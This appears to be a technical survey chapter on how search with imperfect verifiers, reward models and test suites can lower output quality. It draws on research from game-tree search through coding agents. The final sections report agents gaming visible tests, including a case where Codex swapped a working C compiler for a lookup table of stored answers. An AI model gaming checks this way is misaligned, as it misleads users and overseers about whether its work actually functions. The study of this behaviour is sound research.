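The scores in the previous section were graded, but many verifiers only accept or reject. Such a verifier might be unit tests for a program or a language model acting as a judge. The search draws candidates until one passes, then submits it. No later candidate can score higher than one that has passed, so the quality of the result depends on how often accepted candidates are correct.

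### Where the ceiling comes from

Suppose each candidate is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability *f*. The chance that a draw is correct and passes is *a* = τ*p*, and the chance that it passes at all is *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). For the search to submit a correct answer on draw *k*, the first *k* − 1 candidates must fail the check, and the next must be correct and pass. The probability of this is *a*(1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding these up over *N* draws gives

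*a* + *a*(1 − *s*) + … + *a*(1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹ = (*a*/*s*) · (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a search that draws all *N* candidates and submits one at random from those that pass. The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes. The ratio *a*/*s* is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

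The table uses *p* = 0.1, τ = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, so *a* = 0.095 and *s* = 0.14. Coverage is the probability that at least one candidate is correct.

| Candidates (*N*) | Coverage | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | nearly 0 |

In this model, more compute never lowers the chance of a correct answer, but it cannot raise that chance above *a*/*s* = 0.68. After a hundred draws, at least one candidate is almost certainly correct, yet the search still submits a wrong one about a third of the time. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the same limit to compare verifiers, measuring how much each could improve on the unfiltered model with unlimited resampling.

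The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. For every wrong candidate that passes, the number of correct ones that pass is

*p*/(1 − *p*) · τ/*f*,

which is 1/9 × 19, or about 2.1, in the example. A stricter verifier that halves both τ and *f* leaves the ceiling where it was and only makes the search take longer. Raising the ceiling to 0.95 would require cutting *f* from 5% to about 0.6%. The difficulty of the task matters just as much: if only 1% of candidates are correct, the same verifier has a ceiling of 0.16.

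A short trial gives little indication of this. With two draws, the success rate is 0.177, compared with 0.181 if the verifier never accepted a wrong candidate. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that one generally cannot predict performance at large budgets from performance at small ones, either for sampling until a candidate passes or for best-of-*n*.

### When wrong answers are costly

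So far a wrong submission has counted the same as no submission. In practice it can be much worse, for example when a program passes its tests and goes into use with a hidden bug. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and submitting nothing is worth 0. The expected value of the search is then

(*a* − *c* · *f*(1 − *p*))/*s* · (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

This rises with every increase in *N* if *c* is below the odds in the previous formula, and falls if *c* is above them. In the example, the search should continue until something passes if *c* is less than 2.1, and otherwise it shouldn't start.

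A curve that rises and then falls requires a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, estimated such a mixture for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. They classed 58% of the tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87% per sample, and 42% as hard, with a success rate of 13%. In their model, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Putting these figures into the formulas above gives the following:

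| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong | Value if *c* = 1 | Value if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.449 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 0.672 | 0.211 | 0.461 | 0.251 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.280 | 0.434 | 0.154 |

The first attempt settles most of the easy tasks. After two rejections, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard, and only 37% of the programs that pass on hard tasks are correct. Each further attempt therefore adds more wrong submissions than right ones. The number of correct submissions still rises with every attempt, so the decline appears only when wrong answers are penalized.

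Stroebl and colleagues also measured these curves. They drew 200 programs per task from several models, used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier, and graded the accepted programs with the much larger test suite of HumanEval+. The best number of attempts was often below 10. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number was at most 5 for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. These optima do not account for the cost of compute.

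The result depends on a penalty for errors that Stroebl and colleagues chose without measuring it for any real application. The result also varies between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

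### Weaker models and wrong programs that pass

Repeated sampling might let a cheap model match an expensive one by trying more often. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found some support for this. With 250 attempts per task, an open model raised its share of solved software issues from 15.9% to 56%, above the 43% that the best system at the time achieved with one attempt. But the paper counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests. The same tests served as both the verifier and the standard of correctness, so the measurement could not detect errors that the tests missed.

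The ceiling limits how far repeated sampling from a weak model can substitute for a stronger one. If a strong model is right 70% of the time on its first attempt, a weak model with a ceiling of 68% can't match it with any amount of sampling. Stroebl and colleagues found many such pairs on HumanEval+ and on MBPP+, another set of programming tasks with extended tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to integers, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Wrong programs that passed also followed instructions about naming and comments less often than correct ones.

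Iyengar appears to report the opposite. On HumanEval+, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues mainly compare the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar compares *f*, the share of wrong programs that pass. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes fewer of them. If the two models are right 10% and 87% of the time and the tests accept every correct program, their ceilings are 88% and 96%, so the stronger model has the higher ceiling even though its *f* is about twenty times as high.

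So *f* depends on the model as well as the tests. A team that measures *f* on one model and then switches to a better one has to measure it again.

### Picking the highest score

Some verifiers give each candidate a score, so the search can use best-of-*n*. As with graded quality, only the highest-scoring answers matter as *n* grows, so the chance that the selected answer is correct approaches the precision at the very top of the score range, if that precision has a limit. Suppose 80% of the answers a judge scores above 0.5 are correct, but only 40% of those with the very highest scores are. A search that submits a random answer scored above 0.5 has a ceiling of 80%, while best-of-*n* approaches 40%.

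The better method varies by task. Iyengar compared them using published answers from Llama 3.1 70B, scored by Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers that language-model judges accepted. On GPQA's science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, worse than using a single judge (46–49%).

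### Voting

Voting needs no verifier. The program draws many answers and returns the most common one, so each answer's frequency serves as its score. If one answer is more likely than any other, it will win almost every time given enough votes, whether or not it is right. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting's accuracy converges to a limit that depends only on how the model distributes its answers. If a reward model weights the votes, the limit also depends on the reward model.

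The limit can be far below coverage. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Llama 3 8B to each of 128 problems from the MATH dataset. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of their voting or reward-model methods for choosing an answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar used the same samples and found that majority voting stays near 43%. On more than half the problems, then, the model can produce the right answer but produces some wrong answer more often.

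Voting can also get worse with more samples, even when errors carry no penalty. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports this for GPT-3.5 classifying a set of factual claims. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, the model gave the correct label 34% of the time and a particular wrong label 56% of the time, so a large vote always got it wrong.

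The explanation is again that some questions are easy and others are hard. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on 40% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A single answer is then right 58.0% of the time. A majority vote of three raises this to 58.7%, because the gain on the easy questions is larger than the loss on the hard ones. With five votes, accuracy is back at 58.0%, and with unlimited votes it falls to 40%, because the majority is right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one.

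Write α for the share of easy questions, *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the success rates on easy and hard ones, and *K* for an odd number of votes. Chen and colleagues' proof shows that the gain from two more votes is proportional to

α(2*p*₁ − 1)[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]ᴹ − (1 − α)(1 − 2*p*₂)[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]ᴹ, where *M* = (*K* + 1)/2.

Accuracy rises at first if this is positive at *M* = 1. It later falls if *p*₁ + *p*₂ > 1, because *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) is then smaller than *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) and the first term shrinks faster. Chen and colleagues' theorem has the condition on α reversed. As stated, it predicts that accuracy will rise steadily in the example above, but accuracy ends 18 points below its starting value. The error doesn't affect their formula for the best number of votes, which gives 2.7 here, and the nearest odd number is 3.

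### Asking several judges

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and accept a candidate only when most of them approve. Let *T*ₖ be the probability that a majority of *k* judge calls accepts a correct candidate, and *F*ₖ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two, so *k* calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁.

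Taking a majority vote over many judge calls makes the more likely verdict on each answer nearly certain. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted by a judge, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a very large panel accepts 60%. Suppose 40% of candidates are correct, and judges always accept 90% of the correct ones and always reject the other 10%. Extra calls then let in more wrong answers but no more correct ones, so the ceiling (the share of accepted answers that are correct) falls from 56% with one call to 50% with many. But if each call instead has a 60% chance of accepting any correct answer, a large panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel still accepts 60% of wrong answers.

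Iyengar tested eight real language-model judges on MATH-500 and found that going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the condition holds for the pooled figures. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average barely changed, and the extra calls made little difference to the final success rate, which changed by at most 0.3 points. A third of all the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the judges were largely making the same mistakes. On GPQA, by contrast, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate at 64 samples by 4.8 points.

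### Measuring the verifier first

The best choice differs between such similar-looking cases, so Iyengar proposes measuring instead of following a rule. The method, SPLIT, takes a pilot set of tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task. It estimates from these how difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs, and how strongly errors are correlated. It then uses the success formula to choose which models to sample, how many samples to draw, and how many judge calls to make or how strict a threshold to set.

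Correlated failures greatly reduce the benefit of repeated tries. Llama 3 8B solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them at least once. In fact, ten tries solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than expected because it tends to fail on the same problems.

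Across its tests, SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test. A fixed threshold, for example, does badly when there is only one attempt. On real software issues, requiring a judge's score of at least 0.5 cut the success rate of single attempts from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes when there was no other attempt to use instead.

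SPLIT is better at ranking options than at forecasting. When the search picked the highest-scoring candidate on those software issues, extrapolating a power law predicted success more accurately than SPLIT did. The success formula also assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, so it doesn't account for near-duplicate answers. SPLIT also needs a trustworthy label for every pilot answer. Iyengar warns that if the benchmark's definition of correctness is flawed, the planner will optimize for the flaw.

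### Sound verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong candidate. Then *f* = 0, the ceiling is 1, and the success rate is 1 − (1 − τ*p*)ᴺ. Rejecting correct candidates only slows the search. With *p* = 0.1 and a verifier that rejects half of all correct answers, a hundred draws still succeed 99.4% of the time. The search can fail in the long run only if τ*p* is zero, either because the verifier rejects every correct answer the model produces or because the model never produces one. The second case occurs in practice. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 programs per problem from each of eight models in the older Pythia family, and none solved any of the programming contest problems in the test set.

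The standard example of a sound verifier is a proof checker such as Lean, which mechanically checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Brown and colleagues used Lean on 130 formalized maths problems, where any increase in coverage also increases the number of problems solved. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument.

However, the checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone has to translate what they want into that statement, and the checker doesn't verify that translation. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list, and formally requires that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, and one can validly prove that it does. The user forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

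When the statement is fixed and wrong in this way, more search only makes the system more likely to find a valid proof of the wrong statement. If the model writes the statement as well as the proof, the ceiling formula applies again. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 states the intended theorem and proves it, while one in 100 states something weaker and proves that. The checker correctly accepts both, but only 1 in 11 accepted candidates proves what the user wanted. To raise that share, someone has to read the statements, which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

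## Earlier evidence that stronger search can lower quality

Stronger search gave worse results in three fields before today's AI agents existed. Researchers found the effect around 1980 in models of game playing and in the 2010s in machine translation. They also saw it often with reward models before measuring it carefully in 2022. In each case, they could check the results against a standard other than the score that guided the search.

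### Looking further ahead in games

A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it looks a certain number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, and works backwards, assuming that each player always picks their best move. This is called minimax search, and its budget is the number of moves it looks ahead.

Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) described an infinite class of games in which looking further ahead makes the choice of move more and more random. Beal published a similar analysis the same year, and the effect became known as lookahead pathology.

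A small model shows how it happens. Suppose every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player about to move. It is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, and otherwise it is won. The evaluation function misjudges a random 10% of positions of each kind.

Searching one level deeper changes these error rates. The search recognises a lost position only if it evaluates both of the next positions correctly, so its error rate there rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If both moves win, the search misses the win only when it evaluates both wrongly, which happens 1% of the time. If only one move wins, it misses the win 9% of the time. Let *s* be the share of won positions with only one winning move. Two more levels of search multiply a small error rate by about 2*s*, so errors grow with depth if *s* is above one half and shrink if it is below.

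Nau, Beal and Judea Pearl studied board-splitting games whose final outcomes are independent. If the share of won positions, *w*, is the same at every level, then *w* = 1 − *w*², so *w* is 62% and *s* = 2(1 − *w*) is 76%. The table gives the chance of choosing correctly when only one of the two moves wins.

| Levels searched below each move | Independent outcomes (*s* = 76%) | Related outcomes (*s* = 25%) |
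|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 4 | 81% | 96% |
| 6 | 75% | 98% |
| 8 | 69% | 99% |

Chess programs nevertheless got much stronger as they searched deeper, and deeper search was a key reason Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. One explanation is that neighbouring positions in real games have similar prospects. A player who is a queen ahead is still ahead after most moves. Nau (1983) studied a model that creates this similarity by giving each move a value and summing the values along the path. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, cite it among the models showing that correlation between sibling positions is enough to remove the pathology.

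Another explanation is that real games can end early. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (1985), Abramson ran the same game-playing program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made the program play worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised wins at various levels. A search that finds a forced checkmate three moves away no longer depends on an estimate, because the win is certain.

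In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) brought these explanations together. They found the pathology strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values. It was not widespread in real games, but it occurred in some chess endgames and in modified versions of the board game kalah. In *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search*, Bulitko et al. (2003) showed that it also occurs in single-agent search, where looking further ahead can worsen the agent's next move even when its heuristic is admissible. A∗'s guarantee doesn't apply to these agents because it covers a completed search, and they act after searching only a few steps.

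### The same effect in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether UCT, which averages the results of many simulated games, has the same weakness. They generated artificial games in which every won position has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move loses it with an adjustable probability called the critical rate. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 iterations.

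At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually lowered accuracy, regardless of the number of moves per position, the evaluation function or the amount of exploration. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and heavy exploration, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

UCT can fail in this way even if it evaluates every position perfectly. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the part of the tree below the right move has exactly one more winning position at each level than the part below the wrong move. Ten levels down, that is a difference of one position in 1,024. A search that spreads its visits evenly and averages the results can easily miss such a small difference, even though evaluating just the first level would have identified the right move.

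Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens when the exploration setting is extremely high. For a search of 100 iterations, their theorem requires a setting of at least 330, compared with about 1.4 in the standard formula. In their experiments, the decline often appeared at much lower settings. Coquelin and Munos had suggested more exploration as a remedy for UCT's failure on their tree, but here exploration contributes to the decline.

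The experiments don't establish that UCT gets worse with more search in any real game. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates for chess, using a strong chess engine, and found rates above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the positions they sampled. But they ignored draws and counted any advantage, however small, as a win, which probably makes chess look less forgiving of mistakes than it is. The high rates also suggest that similarity between positions is only part of the reason deeper search works in chess.

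### Wider beams and worse translations

A neural translation model writes a translation one word at a time, giving a probability to each possible next word. A translation's score is the product of the probabilities of its words, and beam search looks for the translation with the highest score. Researchers usually measure quality with BLEU, which rates the output's similarity to a human translation from 0 to 100.

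In older statistical translation systems, wider beams typically improved both the score and BLEU, with diminishing returns. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested neural systems on eight language pairs. In almost all of them, quality fell once the beam was wider than some optimum, which ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. The main cause was that wider beams produced shorter translations. Length normalisation, which divides the logarithm of the score by the length of the translation, moved most of the optima to between 30 and 50, but quality still fell beyond them.

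In Lemons and colleagues' sliding-tile tests, widening the beam could lead to a worse result on the score the search was using. In machine translation, wider beams found outputs that scored higher but were worse translations.

Some of these outputs were copies of the original sentence. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, traced them to training examples whose "translation" was the source text. The model gives the first word of a copy a low probability but the remaining words very high ones, so a copy that a narrow beam would drop early can survive in a wider beam. In English-to-French translation, copies rose from 2.6% of outputs with a beam of 1 to 3.5% with a beam of 20.

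The clearest result comes from *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019), which replaced beam search with a search that always finds the model's highest-scoring translation. Like branch and bound, it discards any unfinished translation that already scores below the best finished one, which is safe because adding a word can only lower the score. Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on 2,169 English news sentences, translating them into German.

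| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the highest-scoring output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Exact search was guaranteed to find the model's highest-scoring translation of each sentence, but its output was nearly useless. For 51.8% of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty.

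A long translation scores badly because its score is a product of many probabilities below 1. If each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. The empty translation takes only one step, ending the sentence, so it scores higher if the model gives that step a probability of 0.001. But in a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, many first words are more probable than 0.001, so a beam of 10 drops the empty translation at the start and never compares it with the finished sentence.

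Weak search had therefore hidden a fault in the objective. Developers chose beam widths that gave good BLEU scores, and at those widths the search missed the model's highest-scoring output more than half the time. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such a system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they consider highly unsatisfactory. Even a beam of 100 missed the highest-scoring output for 53.6% of sentences, so ordinary tests with wider beams gave little idea of how bad the optimum was.

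The problem appeared in all four model designs Stahlberg and Byrne tested. A larger and better model scored the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences, about half as often as the model in the table. Simple repairs did not fully solve the problem. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were only slightly longer than that. On about half of the test sentences, length normalisation raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still below the 37.0 of an ordinary beam of 10. With the correct length supplied in advance, exact search reached 37.9. Stronger search therefore helped slightly once the length was right, but the correct length isn't available to a real translation system.

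### Measuring overoptimization of reward models

The same question applies to best-of-*n* with a reward model, but checking it against human judgement would require an enormous number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. They treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and measured the winners' gold scores.

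They express the strength of selection as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the model's ordinary output. For best-of-*n*, the average gain in gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and it is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Suppose quality peaks at a divergence of 3, or about 54 samples. The formula then predicts that best-of-*n* is no better than a single sample at a divergence of 12, or about 440,000 samples. The decline is slow when measured in samples because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

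Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then checked it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was *d*(α − β log *d*). It moved the model much further than best-of-*n* did for the same gain, so the same divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimization.

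As proxy size increased, β fell smoothly, so quality declined more slowly, and the best achievable gold score rose. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Increasing the answering model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from selection because its first answers were already better, but the gold score still peaked at almost the same divergence.

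Results for individual questions vary a lot around the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 samples, a description of a tornado highest among 100 to 1,000 samples, and a description of a pothole highest among 30,000. The gold model scored these answers 0.48, −0.34 and 0.55, so it rated the pothole above the sponge, which is the riddle's usual answer.

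That preference illustrates the experiment's main limitation, which is that the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. The curves measure only how far one model departs from another. Gao and colleagues point out that they don't capture the gap between what raters label as good and what people actually want. The gold and proxy models also both came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that the experiment cannot detect. Gao and colleagues also warn that the trends could break if a model deliberately manipulated its scorer, which none of the models tested was capable of doing.

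### Replications and revisions

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar pattern in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted them about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for any one formula. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the single peak with a theorem, but it holds only under narrower conditions than they state.

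In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-*n* on 128 prompts with up to 8,192 answers each.

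They first derive a limit on the possible gain. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no way of using *M* comparisons can raise average quality by more than

σ√(2 · min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *K* is the divergence allowed and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant, and the best of *m* draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 log *m*) above average.

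In the experiments, the peak gain was nearly linear in √(log *M*). For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a line in *M*. A line in log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, so for that proxy the data are enough to rule out fast growth but not to determine the exact curve. Both curves grow slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested only up to 8,192 samples, so they would underestimate the peak for any proxy whose results were still improving at that point.

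Their theory doesn't by itself explain why quality falls. In their model, if the proxy gave each answer the best quality estimate the available comparisons allow, expected quality would level off as selection got stronger, but never fall. Quality falls only if the proxy systematically misjudges some answers. Gao and colleagues suspect that selection pushes towards unusual answers on which the proxy has had little training. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and then overrate extremely long ones.

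### Why the failures differ

In translation and with reward models, stronger search found answers that scored higher but were worse. Game-tree pathology can occur in minimax even when evaluation errors are purely random, because a deeper search gives more of them a chance to change the result. A perfect evaluation function would prevent this in minimax, but UCT can still go wrong with one because of how it averages.

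Better scorers reduced the loss of quality in both language-model cases. The larger translation model scored empty output highest about half as often as the smaller one, and larger proxy reward models raised peak quality and slowed the decline that followed. Neither improvement made unlimited search safe, but changing which outputs the search compares can help more. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length of the translation, exact search became slightly better than beam search.

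More search also helped in many of these settings, at least up to a point. It made chess programs stronger and improved statistical translation. In neural translation, a beam of 10 scored one BLEU point higher than picking the most probable word at each step, and best-of-*n* initially raised the gold score. Someone who tested only small budgets would have seen these gains but not the later decline.

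The three kinds of evidence also rest on different standards of quality. In the artificial games, the right move is known by construction, but real games may not share their structure. BLEU is only a rough measure of translation quality, but an empty translation is clearly useless even without it. The reward-model curves depend most on their standard, because another model's scores determine where quality peaks, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work.

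## Coding and research agents given more search

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. It reads a specification, writes a solution, runs the tests it has, and revises the code when some of them fail. An outer program usually manages this loop and chooses which version the agent should work on next. When the budget runs out, it typically returns the version that passes the most tests. Research agents work the same way with other scores, such as the error of a forecasting model or the running time of a program.

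A coding agent that keeps its best-scoring version is running an anytime search, because it has a version to return from the first step and the best score so far never falls. The score is a proxy, as it is in best-of-*n* with a reward model. But best-of-*n* draws its candidates independently, while a coding agent sees the score and often the tests, so it writes each new version to raise the score.

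Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the distance between an answer's score and its true quality the proxy-quality gap:

|*s*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|.

Akhbari argues that, as in the optimizer's curse, this gap may widen as the system ranks more candidates. The gap depends on the total number of candidates, so spreading a budget over more rounds of improvement doesn't necessarily help. In one system that Akhbari reviews, agents ran the same method with many random seeds and shared only the best result, which raised the score without improving the method.

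### Visible and hidden tests

Measuring the gap requires a measure of quality that is closer to the truth than the tests the agent sees. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a second set of tests hidden from the agent. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

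Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test might use all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and the reference version passes both sets of tests. The measure is

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

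Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". It estimates the proxy-quality gap by using hidden tests as a stand-in for true quality, and it can be large even when the agent hasn't tried to game anything.

They tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with several other models. They combined these agents with three search strategies:

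| Strategy | What the agent works on next | What the search returns |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | The best-scoring version so far, with the option of starting new branches | The best-scoring version |
| Linear | The latest version | The latest version |
| Autoresearch | A single line of revisions that keeps the best-scoring version | The best-scoring version |

Most combinations passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden results with every strategy. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE and did better on the hidden tests with the other two strategies. Keeping the best visible score therefore did not consistently help or hurt.

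The choice of model mattered more than the choice of strategy. Weaker models passed about as many visible tests as stronger ones but far fewer hidden tests. When visible scores are close to 100%, the search also has little information for choosing between candidates. If two databases pass every visible test, they get the same score, even if one passes all the hidden tests and the other only a third.

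### The gap as the search continues

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap at each step of the search, reporting the typical gap (the mean over the middle half of the runs) and the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. More search did not eliminate the typical gap for any agent. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps than OpenCode, but their gaps grew later in the search. The typical gap also grew under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The 90th percentile remained high throughout and often rose.

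One run, in which the task was to write a C compiler, shows how a search can lose a good solution. Codex, working under AIDE, first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looks up the answers there.

| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
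| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% |

AIDE selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. This raised the incumbent's score by 44 points, consistent with the anytime guarantee, but reduced the share of hidden tests passed from 43% to zero. The user would have been better off stopping the search before it found the table.

The averages don't show whether such losses are typical, because the gap between the visible and hidden scores can grow while the program improves. Suppose a program passes 30% of both sets of tests at first, and later passes 90% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones. The gap has grown from zero to 30 points, but the program passes twice as many hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues' step-by-step curves show the gap but not the hidden score, so they show that the visible score can become more misleading as the search continues,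 but don't establish a hacking threshold beyond which the typical program gets worse.

An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, has the same limitation. Its agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model that used it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a faster kernel was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents find most of the genuine improvements early and that later gains come increasingly from exploiting the proxy. This is evidence of wasted compute, but it doesn't show that training became slower between steps 10 and 100.

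### Gaming or unfinished work

The lookup table is a clear case of gaming, but Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share the information they needed. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. A human programmer relying on the same tests could have made the same mistake in good faith.

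Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, to see whether agents had only lacked the right feedback. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. They conclude that some combinations are hard to implement, but that explanation seems incomplete. If the visible score includes the new tests, an agent that can't combine features should fail those too, which would narrow the gap.

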